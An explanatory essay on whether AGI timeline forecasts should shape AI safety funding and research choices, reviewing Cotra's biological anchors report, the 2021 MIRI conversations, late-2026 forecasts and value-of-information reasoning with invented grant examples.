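# Should AGI timelines change what AI safety researchers and funders do?

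## The forecasts and the people who disagreed about using them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Nobody has built it yet, though several companies are trying. AI safety is a small field of research on how to keep such systems from causing a catastrophe. Its researchers have to choose which problems to work on, and its funders have to decide whom to fund and how fast to spend, without knowing whether AGI is a few years or several decades away. Since about 2020, some of them have put a good deal of effort into estimating when AGI will arrive. Others think no such estimate is good enough to plan around.

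### Timelines and medians

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives, with some probability on each year and perhaps some on never. Most people quote only the median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. Two people with very different medians may still agree about the near future, as a comparison of three invented forecasters shows.

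| Forecaster | AGI within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 75% | 20 years |
| B | 25% | 35% | 50% | 40 years |
| C | 5% | 50% | 95% | 20 years |

A's and B's median forecasts are twenty years apart, but their probabilities of AGI in the next decade differ by only five percentage points. If a decision depends on what happens in that decade, A and B should mostly agree about it. A and C have the same median, but A thinks AGI within ten years is six times as likely as C does.

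Some forecasts are about transformative AI rather than AGI. Transformative AI is the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many narrower systems might together transform the economy before any single one could do all of a person's intellectual work, so a date for either is only a rough guide to a date for the other.

### MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the 2021 dialogues

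The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It was among the first to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), put Open Philanthropy's funds at $20 billion and thought this was probably most of the money in AI safety. Its staff's beliefs about when AGI would arrive could therefore affect the whole field.

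In the autumn of 2021 MIRI hosted a long series of written conversations on Discord and published the logs, almost unedited, as *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. The participants included Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Richard Ngo, who had by then joined OpenAI. Yudkowsky explained the reason for the exercise in his first message to Ngo, on 5 September: he thought alignment was extremely difficult, some people evidently did not, and such an important disagreement ought to be resolved.

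Timing was thus a side issue at first, raised when Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how AI would progress. By MIRI's summary, Christiano held that the essential technology already existed and that companies would scale it up steadily "over the coming decades". Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that its arrival was hard to predict, and that it would probably come as a surprise. The two also worked out the terms of a bet on when an AI would succeed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. On 19 October, in an essay written as a fictional dialogue, Yudkowsky argued that the method behind Open Philanthropy's own forecast gave no information about when AGI would arrive. Karnofsky published a reply on 23 December.

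### The biological anchors report

Cotra wrote that forecast in 2020. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and in what year somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. Computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations; training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23. She estimated the computation needed from six comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title, weighting each by how plausible she found it. She assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that the most anyone would spend on training one model would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that. In her model, transformative AI arrives once the largest training budget covers the cost. Combining the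 anchors, she estimated a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

| Anchor | FLOPs to train, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, learning from tasks that last minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| The same, tasks that last hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| The same, tasks that last years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Computation a human brain does while growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
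| Computation of all animal brains over the course of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low, according to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

The estimates span seventeen orders of magnitude, and Cotra was open about how rough they were. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released the report, she called the numbers "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the main charts on their own, since the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Even so, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065 when Alexander changed the weights, cut the share of national income that a company might spend by a factor of ten, lowered economic growth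 and replaced both halving times. Other forecasts were similar. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also had a median of 2052, though they may have read Cotra, and 352 AI experts surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues before the report existed gave 2062.

### How the forecast has aged

Alexander revisited the report four years later in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He concludes that the 2050s no longer seem plausible and that serious estimates now run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had already moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. He thinks her broad picture has held up well, because progress came from ever larger amounts of computation, and spending and chip prices moved roughly as she had expected.

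Most of the error came from one input, the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. Cotra had expected efficiency to rise about 30% each year, but it tripled each year. She had started from a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every sixteen months. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a simple, well-defined test than on a general one. Later work suggested instead that efficiency rises fastest on hard tasks, where the easy gains have yet to be made. Cotra had warned that she had studied algorithmic efficiency the least of the model's four main parts.

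Together, the trends in Cotra's model made training about 3.6 times more powerful each year. The real figure, from Epoch AI's data, was 10.7. Going from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOPs to the middle anchor of 10^33 is a factor of 10^10, which takes roughly 10 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth, in years. That is 18 years at 3.6, or 2038, and a little under ten at 10.7, or 2030. (Cotra's median was later than 2038 partly because she gave weight to anchors that required more compute.) In 2025, John Crox did a full recalculation by putting Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which moved the result from a median of 2043 to 2030.

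Alexander had missed this in his earlier test because he made algorithms improve faster and nearly everything else go slower, and the effects partly cancelled. Agreement with other forecasts was no protection either.

How bad the miss was depends on what readers wanted from the report. According to MIRI's summary, Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that Open Philanthropy meant the result as a soft upper bound, not a point estimate. An upper bound is not wrong just because the true date is earlier. Cotra's distribution also allowed for an early arrival, but it gave only a 10% chance by 2031 and less than that by today's typical median date. Readers who remembered that 10% were still better informed than those who remembered only "2052".

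Alexander also gives Yudkowsky partial credit. Yudkowsky had expected AGI before 2050, either because current methods would succeed quickly or because somebody would find better ones, and so far the first seems to be happening. It is less clear whether a change of method has also helped. Around 2024, companies learned to get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question, and the length of the tasks AI could complete began to grow faster. Alexander thinks this change was too small to be the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind, but Cotra's model did not include this source of progress.

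### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Several well-known forecasts have moved to earlier dates in the past few months. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence, AI beyond the best human experts, was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

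AI's results in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. AI won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and the following year solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the subject. Patel grants the philosopher Toby Ord's point that these systems have shown little ability to ask deep new questions, but argues that persistence and wide knowledge help a great deal in AI research, which mostly aims to find methods that measurably work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls the claim that current models could already take over office work "totally wrong", because they still lack basic abilities to learn.

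*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, records a debate between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. They disagree chiefly about a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI systems find ways to use a fixed stock of computers more efficiently, the resulting better systems find further ways, and years of progress fit into months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Patel reports that neither considers this a huge difference, because society needs a plan at either probability. The two are close to forecasters A and B in the table above, since Erdil's median is more than a decade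 later than Kokotajlo's but he still takes the next three years seriously.

Christiano, who in 2021 spoke of timelines of decades, has shortened his more than most. He now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Part of the spread between the forecast dates comes from different definitions, since full automation is a more demanding target than an AI that matches the best researchers.

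The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On a combined index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times, or 1.4 times with other developers' models included. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is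 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings.

That estimate is consistent with both Patel's and Erdil's views. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A doubled pace would not by itself bring AGI by 2030, but it does mean that a forecast extending the trend of 2024 and 2025 is probably too slow.

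When the dialogues took place in 2021, Cotra gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and her median was about thirty years away. Both were realistic possibilities for people deciding what to fund or study. Patel and Kokotajlo would now put most of their probability on less than five years. Which choices would change depending on whether AGI is ten or thirty years away?

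## When an estimate of the date can change a decision

An estimate of when AGI will arrive matters to a decision if different plausible dates would make different options best. A funder who would make the same grant at every plausible date can ignore the estimate, however uncertain it is.

### Two grants and two dates

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two grants and believes AGI will arrive in either ten years or thirty. Grant A pays for tools to test AI systems and does 10 units of good regardless of when AGI arrives. Grant B pays to educate promising teenagers who may become safety researchers. Few of them would be ready in ten years, so B does only 2 units of good if AGI arrives then, but 25 if it takes thirty years. The numbers are invented, and a unit could be any fixed reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

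If the ten-year date has probability p, B does 2p + 25(1 − p) = 25 − 23p units of good on average. That is more than A's 10 when p is below 15/23, about 65%.

| Chance that AGI takes ten years, not thirty | Grant A | Grant B, on average | Better grant | Gain from learning the true date first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 22.7 | B | 0.8 |
| 30% | 10 | 18.1 | B | 2.4 |
| 50% | 10 | 13.5 | B | 4.0 |
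| 65% | 10 | 10.1 | B, barely | 5.2 |
| 80% | 10 | 6.6 | A | 3.0 |
| 95% | 10 | 3.2 | A | 0.8 |

A funder whose estimate rises from 30% to 50% should still choose B, despite the large change in their view of AGI. If it rises from 50% to 80%, they should switch to A. They should also switch if it rises from 64% to 66%, but at 66% A is better by less than a fifth of a unit, so a mistake there would hardly matter.

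All this assumes that the funder cares only about the average result. A more cautious funder might prefer A's certain 10 units at 50%. Making many grants like B would not spread the risk, because an early AGI would ruin them all at once.

### What a better forecast is worth

The last column of the table shows the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns a fact before choosing. Health economists use it to decide which studies to fund, and *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to calculate it. At 50%, a funder who could learn the true date would choose A half the time and B the other half, for an average of 17.5 units. Without knowing the date, the funder's best choice is B, which averages 13.5. Learning the date is therefore worth 4 units,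 which is the most that any forecast could be worth to this funder.

Real forecasting research is worth less than perfect information, because it only shifts the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues therefore separate the value of perfect information from the value of a particular study. Suppose a study would leave the funder at either 40% or 60%, with equal chances. B is better in both cases, so the study is worth nothing. A study that would leave them at 30% or 70% is worth 0.55 units, because it would sometimes make them switch to A. One that would leave them at 20% or 80% is still worth only 1.7 units.

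Whether 0.55 units justifies the price of the study depends on how much money the forecast will guide. The 0.55 units are about 4% of what B achieves on average. If the good done grew in proportion to the money spent, a funder with $100 million to give could pay almost $4 million for the study, and a donor with $1,000 could pay almost $40. But many people can use the same published forecast, so it may be worth producing even if no one would pay for all of it alone.

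Real choices also involve more than two possible dates, so the median may not settle them. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) considers whether someone should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy that would make each later year of work 40% more effective. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the options are equally good, since five years at 1.4 times the usual effectiveness equal seven ordinary years. With the probability spread over many dates, the degree is slightly better. It becomes the worse option once tlevin assumes that work counts for three times as much if the important decisions come before 2029. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026) calls this difference in how much work counts leverage, and treats it separately from how likely each date is.

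### Four claims that people run together

People arguing about timelines often mix up four claims: that AGI could arrive soon, that its median date is a particular year, that better forecasting research is worth its cost, and that public talk about dates does good. Someone can accept that AGI could arrive soon and reject the other three.

A person believes that AGI could arrive soon if they think the probability of its arriving in the next several years is too large to ignore. Rohin Shah, a participant in the 2021 dialogues, thought this belief was enough for technical work. It is not enough to choose between grants A and B, because a funder who puts the probability at 30% and one who puts it at 80% both hold it.

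A median is a much more specific claim, and readers easily mistake one for the other. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027*. By then Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the discussion under Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026). A co-author explained there that Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they began writing, and that changing the date in a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. In January 2026 the project had to correct press reports and point out that its authors had never been confident of 2027, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

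Medians also move quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An automated coder arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The distribution behind such a median is usually wide. Kokotajlo is known for early dates, yet by Ord's reading, his forecast in March 2026 gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, and 37% in 2033 or later.

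Whether forecasting research is worth its cost depends on whether it improves decisions, and there is little evidence on that. A former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argues in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that effective altruists have put nearly $100 million into forecasting of all kinds and cannot point to clearly better decisions that resulted. Money for malaria nets, by contrast, has measurably saved lives. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received tens of millions of dollars for such work, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that its forecasts have influenced AI companies' safety policies and government agencies, but that most of the details are confidential.

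The reply does give one public example. Forecasters in a tournament run by the institute expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, which is partly why Coefficient Giving invited proposals for better ones. This is the right kind of evidence because a forecast changed what a funder did. But the forecast was about benchmarks, not the date of AGI, and the reply does not estimate how much good the change did. It also concedes that experts and practised forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, which makes asking them less useful.

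Even if forecasts are useful in private, discussing them publicly needs a separate justification. A Stanford teaching slide, *Value-of-Information*, states the rule that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off, but this rule covers one person who learns something before choosing. A published date also affects what other people do, and may do harm, for instance by encouraging investors to put more money into the race to build AGI.

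### Brundage on timeline research

Miles Brundage worked on AI policy at OpenAI when he posted *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 July 2022. He accepted that dates matter and had contributed to forecasts himself, but he thought more work on timelines would add less than people expected (Brundage, 2022).

In his view, early research on timelines was meant to inform decisions and to show that AGI was a serious possibility. By 2022 it had largely achieved the second aim. Surveys found that AI researchers considered AGI plausible this century, Stuart Russell, the co-author of the leading AI textbook, had written a book that took it seriously, and government reports had begun to mention it without dismissing it. Slightly better evidence of the same sort was unlikely to persuade people who still disagreed, and governments could act without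 everyone agreeing.

He also doubted that forecasts help much with decisions. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues correctly and confidently expected AI to get much better at producing language and images, but this did not help them prepare very much. They still had to examine each system as it appeared, including for risks that nobody could have foreseen, and coordinate with other organisations. In about a decade of work on AI policy, he had seen few cases where a more confident forecast would have helped, beyond convincing people to take AGI seriously.

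He said this was because most of the useful actions are the same across a reasonable range of dates, though they would differ if AGI were one year away rather than a hundred. His examples included better risk assessment, serious regulation, basic safety research and competent people in companies and governments. Many of these would also help with existing AI.

This argument leaves out how a funder with a limited budget should choose among worthwhile actions. Grant A is worth making at either date, but at 50% B is still better by 3.5 units. The funder needs to know which action to pay for first and how much to spend on it, and the date may affect both. Carl Shulman raised a version of this objection in the comments. He argued that some projects, such as paying for an AI company to stay at the frontier, could use up all the money in effective altruism, and that doubling the probability of AGI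 within ten years could justify spending twice as much on a given result. Brundage replied that he would probably include this as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the essay. Another commenter reported saying about once a week, in conversations about careers or movement building, that it all depended on timelines.

Brundage's claim that researchers had already made the easy gains has held up only in part. It was mostly true of persuading people within the field, but tlevin pointed out in a 2025 comment that most people outside it, including many who might make the most important decisions about AI, still did not expect such powerful systems within a decade. Forecasts have also since moved by decades. A funder who went from Cotra's 10% chance of AGI within ten years to 80% would have switched from B to A, so an accurate forecast in 2022 could have been worth a lot.

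It is harder to say whether more research would have produced that forecast. Much of the change came from watching AI improve, which required no special study. But a few more months studying algorithmic progress might have caught most of the error in Cotra's report. That would probably have been a better use of a forecaster's time than another survey of opinion, though nobody could have been sure in advance.

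### Elmore on plans that work at any date

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI models. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close, and should get on with reducing it. She wrote that a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be a good one. A campaign for a pause makes sense whether AGI arrives soon or much later.

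She had seen people abandon projects that would do the most good in 2029 and spend months looking for faster, worse ones. They treated the median date as a deadline after which nothing would count. This is a mistake, because AGI is as likely to arrive after the median date as before it, and a project may do some good before its impact peaks. Ord gives the example of a book that has a one in five chance of coming out too late and so keeps 80% of its expected value. Grant B is a more extreme case. At 50%, it has an even chance of achieving almost nothing, but it is still the better grant.

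A robust plan can still give up a lot of value. A achieves the same amount whatever the date, but a funder who chooses it for that reason loses 3.5 units at 50% and 8.1 at 30%. The forecast is irrelevant only if one option is better than the others at every plausible date. For example, if A did 26 units of good, it would beat B in both cases, and the funder would gain nothing from knowing the date.

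Elmore thinks slowing AI down is in that stronger position, because she sees almost no chance of steering its technical development instead. Someone who agrees can reasonably ignore timelines when choosing what to support. But doing so assumes that a pause is achievable and that the alternatives are poor, not just that a pause would be useful at any date.

Some of a campaign's smaller choices do depend on the date. In the comments on Elmore's post, tlevin asked whether the current US administration would make the most important decisions about AI, and whether the people making them would remember what campaigners had said in 2025. The answers affect which politicians to approach and whether to spend money on publicity now. Elmore did not think anyone could forecast well enough to plan around such details, but she agreed that choosing a career was one of the better reasons to think about timelines.

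Her advice is most convincing as a case against reacting to small changes. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda commented that it matters whether AGI is two, five, twenty or many more years away, but that finer distinctions often don't matter. Benjamin Todd, who writes career advice, also opposed adjusting plans every month, though he thought forecasts had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider theirs. The example supports both views. A funder who started on B at 60% should not abandon it at 66%, because the gain is tiny and switching has costs. At 90%, A is better by 5.7 units, so even an expensive change of plan may be worthwhile.

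### When AGI may be two to five years away

Now suppose that AGI might also arrive in three years, too soon for B to achieve anything, while A still does 10 units of good. B is then the better grant only if the thirty-year date has a probability of at least 35–40%, depending on how the remaining probability is divided between three years and ten. People who think AGI will very probably arrive within five years should choose A. Finding out whether it is three years away or ten would not change their choice, because A is better in both cases.

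At this range, though, the funder can no longer realistically assume that A does the same good at any date, because every grant has a lead time, a delay between paying for something and its first useful result. If the testing tools take four years to build, they will be useless for an AGI that arrives in three. The funder then does need to distinguish three years from ten, and may have to look for a third grant that works faster.

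johnswentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, used lead times to argue that most disagreements about dates did not matter. He estimated that it would take at most about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best alignment idea available at any given moment. Unless AGI had a real chance of arriving sooner than that, researchers should keep looking for better ideas. For recruiting and training people, he put the limit at about five years. The difference between ten years and thirty might matter greatly for humanity's chances of survival, but he thought it would change few decisions.

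Grant B is an exception, because educating teenagers takes more than five years to produce results. The argument is sound for work with shorter lead times, but it now leads to a different conclusion. In 2022, johnswentworth could say that most forecasters were very confident AGI would not arrive within 18 months. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo gave a median of mid-2028 for an automated coder, a milestone that falls short of AGI. That date is now only about 18 months away. Researchers who expect AGI soon after an automated coder have to decide whether to keep looking for better ideas or start applying the best existing ones.

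## MIRI's 2021 argument for planning without a date

Brundage and Elmore doubted that better dates would change many decisions. Yudkowsky had already made a more basic objection, that nobody could produce better dates. He argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), the fictional dialogue about Open Philanthropy's biological anchors forecast. In it he debates the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, an unnamed forecaster in 2006 and Open Philanthropy in 2020, who all estimate AGI's date from the computation that brains or evolution have used. His argument comes down to four steps:

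1. People almost never predict correctly when a new technology will arrive, and often fail even two years ahead.
2. AGI's date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate only the computing power.
3. Forecasters should throw away a model that has to guess the other two quantities, because wide error bars do not repair it.
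4. Planners should therefore adopt a general policy that expects no more than two years of warning.

The conclusion also needs a premise that Yudkowsky never states: that one policy is close to the best at every plausible date.

### People's record at dating inventions

Yudkowsky thinks it is fairly easy to predict that AGI will arrive eventually, since human brains show that general intelligence is possible and researchers keep making progress, but much harder to predict the year. He compares the difference to that between warning that a pandemic will happen some day and predicting that one will start in November 2019. He points out that some people expected powered flight and nuclear weapons decades too early, while others thought they were fifty years away when they were two. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903.

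We can't infer how often forecasts fail from two famous surprises, since few people remember the inventions that arrived roughly on time. One commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* complained that Yudkowsky had not compared biological forecasts with any other method. In the 2021 dialogues, Christiano said that extending trends had worked extraordinarily well compared with other ways of forecasting. Yudkowsky agreed that it had worked for solar power and computer chips, but he thought Moravec had predicted the chips correctly and then failed as soon as he tried to derive anything else from that prediction.

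Moravec may not have failed. By Yudkowsky's account, he predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when a $10 million supercomputer would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. But in his book Moravec also expected a $1,000 personal computer to match the brain by 2030, and he wrote of human equivalence in forty years, which would be 2028. Cotra thought Moravec meant the later date, because researchers would need cheap machines to experiment on. Yudkowsky recalled a graph that showed human-level hardware arriving in 2012, and supposed that he had dismissed the 2030 figure as a foolish extrapolation when he first read the book.

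The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Nobody has built AGI yet, so neither forecast has come true. But Patel and Kokotajlo now expect it at about that time, so both forecasts look far better than Yudkowsky's subtitle, *The Trick That Never Works*, suggests. This may still be luck, since people made many forecasts in those decades and some were bound to be close to any given date.

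Yudkowsky was also suspicious because Open Philanthropy's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050, which fit the writer Charles Platt's joke that every AI forecast puts the breakthrough thirty years after the forecast is made. If forecasters adjust their uncertain inputs until the answer sounds reasonable, the answer reflects only their sense of what is reasonable. Commenters compared Platt's rule with past forecasts collected by the research group AI Impacts, and one found that forecasts made since 1994 typically put AGI about 35 years ahead.

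That pattern no longer holds. Platt's rule would now give 2056, which is later than any of the serious estimates Alexander describes. Forecasters did respond to the evidence, though slowly.

### Computing power and the two unknowns

Yudkowsky thought AGI becomes possible when the computing power people can afford reaches the amount they need to build it. The amount they can afford rises over time, and Moravec and Cotra could both plot that rise from decades of data. The amount they need falls as they learn more about building minds. How fast it falls depends on how fast knowledge grows and on how much computing power each advance saves, and Yudkowsky thought nobody could measure either.

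He illustrates this with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the joke, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Suppose this were exactly true and the cleverest people had an IQ of 190. If destroying the world now took an IQ of 200, they would be able to do it in fifteen years. If it took 230, they would be able to do it in sixty. People who knew the rate of decline but not the starting point would know that the danger was growing, but not when it would become urgent.

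Yudkowsky also thinks biology is the wrong source for the starting point. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that comparing their power use doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, and he expects the same is true of comparing their computation.

The best reply is one he has Moravec make: computing power grows so quickly that an estimate of how much is needed could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still miss the date by only ten years. The same is true of Cotra's report, so someone with no idea which of its anchors was right could still have said something useful about the date. At the growth rate she assumed, computing power takes about 31 years to grow from her lowest anchor to her highest. At the actual rate it takes less than 17, though spending could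 not grow so fast for that long.

This assumes that people can turn more computing power into more intelligence, which was not true of many older methods. Yudkowsky suspected that models with GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Companies changed their training methods as they scaled up, so nobody ran exactly the experiment he described, but GPT-3's successors went much further than he expected. He also doubted mixture-of-experts, a technique that activates only part of a network for each input, and mentioned it mainly as an example of the kind of advance that could make Cotra's numbers wrong. The technique is now standard in large models. He correctly expected more efficient methods to appear but misjudged which ones, as one would expect from his own argument.

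Open Philanthropy's model did allow for growing knowledge, by halving the computation required every two to three years. Yudkowsky pointed out that, at this rate, the requirement fell about fiftyfold over the fifteen years to 2021, so someone using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with fifty times as much computation. He thought this absurd, since researchers in 2006 could barely train networks more than a few layers deep.

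Cotra replied in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that, under her definition, a good research team has two to five years to work out how to use the extra computing power. On that basis, she thought a team could have matched the GPT models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation. She thought a team could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, several years earlier with significantly more computation, though she was not sure how much more.

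Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on computing power more broadly. He argued that over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so if both contribute to progress, forecasters should focus mostly on computing power. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected that even a constant number of researchers keeps finding better algorithms. She doubted that alpha-beta pruning, the search method behind classic chess programs, could match AlphaGo at Go with any reasonable increase in computing power.

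Chess experiments that Christiano had commissioned gave some support to each side, depending on which year's standard of play was the target. Winning the 1995 computer chess championship would have taken about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget with modern software, and less than a thousandth with modern hardware and the old software. But software looks much more important if the target is the 2015 standard, because the old programs gain little from extra computing power.

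### Repairing a forecast or throwing it away

Cotra expected her numbers to be uncertain, so she combined six anchors and gave a wide range of dates. Yudkowsky replied that combining six estimates of the wrong quantity does not produce an estimate of the right one and, worse, that a long report full of alternative calculations makes readers trust the result more. He thought the possible error was large enough that Open Philanthropy should have thrown the model out and started again.

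A character called Humbali then objects that Yudkowsky might be wrong, so he should move at least some of the way towards a wider distribution centred on 2050. Yudkowsky asks whether a median 50,000 years away would be even more modest. That distribution is far wider, but it gives AGI only about a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, which is a very confident claim. Widening a distribution always takes probability away from some dates. Cotra's gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2031, and a reader who took its width as a sign of caution could miss how unlikely it made an early AGI.

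The Open Philanthropy character has a better objection. If AGI needs no more computation than the report allows, then the report's date is a soft upper bound, which is informative. If AGI might need much more, Yudkowsky has no grounds for saying that the date is too late. Yudkowsky grants that this objection has some force. He maintains that the method provides very little information about when AGI will arrive and, separately, he thinks the report's dates are too late based on his own understanding of AI.

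Daniel Kokotajlo, whose later forecasts are described above, wanted to keep Cotra's framework but replace its biological anchors with his own probabilities for how much computation AGI would need using 2020 methods. He thought 10^35 FLOPs would probably be enough, and used the result to advise people on whether to go to graduate school and which research to start. Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, replied in the same discussion that Kokotajlo had no real evidence for those probabilities, and that this was the gap Yudkowsky had pointed out.

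Later events support Kokotajlo's approach. Researchers can measure how quickly algorithms improve, unlike the required IQ in the mad-science example, and Crox's recalculation used such measurements. Yudkowsky correctly identified growing knowledge as the weak point, but forecasters could fix much of the problem by replacing one input.

But nobody had made that correction in 2021. Someone who rejected the forecast and said "I don't know" would have been better prepared for the next five years than someone who planned for 2052.

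### Two years of warning

Yudkowsky's practical advice, given in one sentence near the end of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, is that people with no special knowledge of the date should assume they need "a general policy which doesn't get more than two years of warning". He says those who don't watch the signs closely may get even less.

This is a claim about warning time, the period between clear signs that AGI is near and its arrival. It does not mean that AGI is two years away. Someone could follow the policy for thirty years before anything happened, but they could not know in advance that they had that long. The policy rules out any plan that depends on a signal that comes many years before AGI. For example, a funder could not plan to start a ten-year training programme once AGI is fifteen years off, because nobody will be able to tell them when that is.

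Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to secrecy. In September 2021 he told a group of invited researchers that AI companies should already be letting staff keep dangerous discoveries unpublished. He argued that if companies waited until a system was obviously about to become AGI, almost everything needed to build it would already be public, and another group could catch up in about three months. On this view, companies should start now whether AGI is five or thirty years away.

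Nate Soares argued that AGI would probably arrive with little notice. When a technology is very far away, he said, experts can name specific obstacles. Fifteen years earlier they had named image recognition, Go and help with programming, and AI had since overcome most of these. By 2021 he could no longer name a concrete obstacle, so he would not have been shocked to hear that someone was on the verge of AGI. He thought that news might come in two years or in twenty, and he put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%.

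Christiano expected more warning than Yudkowsky did. He thought that AI that took years to improve itself would come before AI that could do it in hours. He also thought AI's output might double every year for several years before the doubling time fell to six months and then three, so anyone watching would see the acceleration. Yudkowsky accepted that slower systems would come first but did not think they had to come years earlier. If Christiano was right, planners could put off some preparations that Yudkowsky wanted to start at once.

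### The premise the argument leaves out

The date AGI arrives can affect what people should do even if nobody can predict it. A funder choosing between the testing tools and the teenagers' education from the previous section has to judge how likely the early date is. A funder who ignores every published forecast just makes that judgement by intuition.

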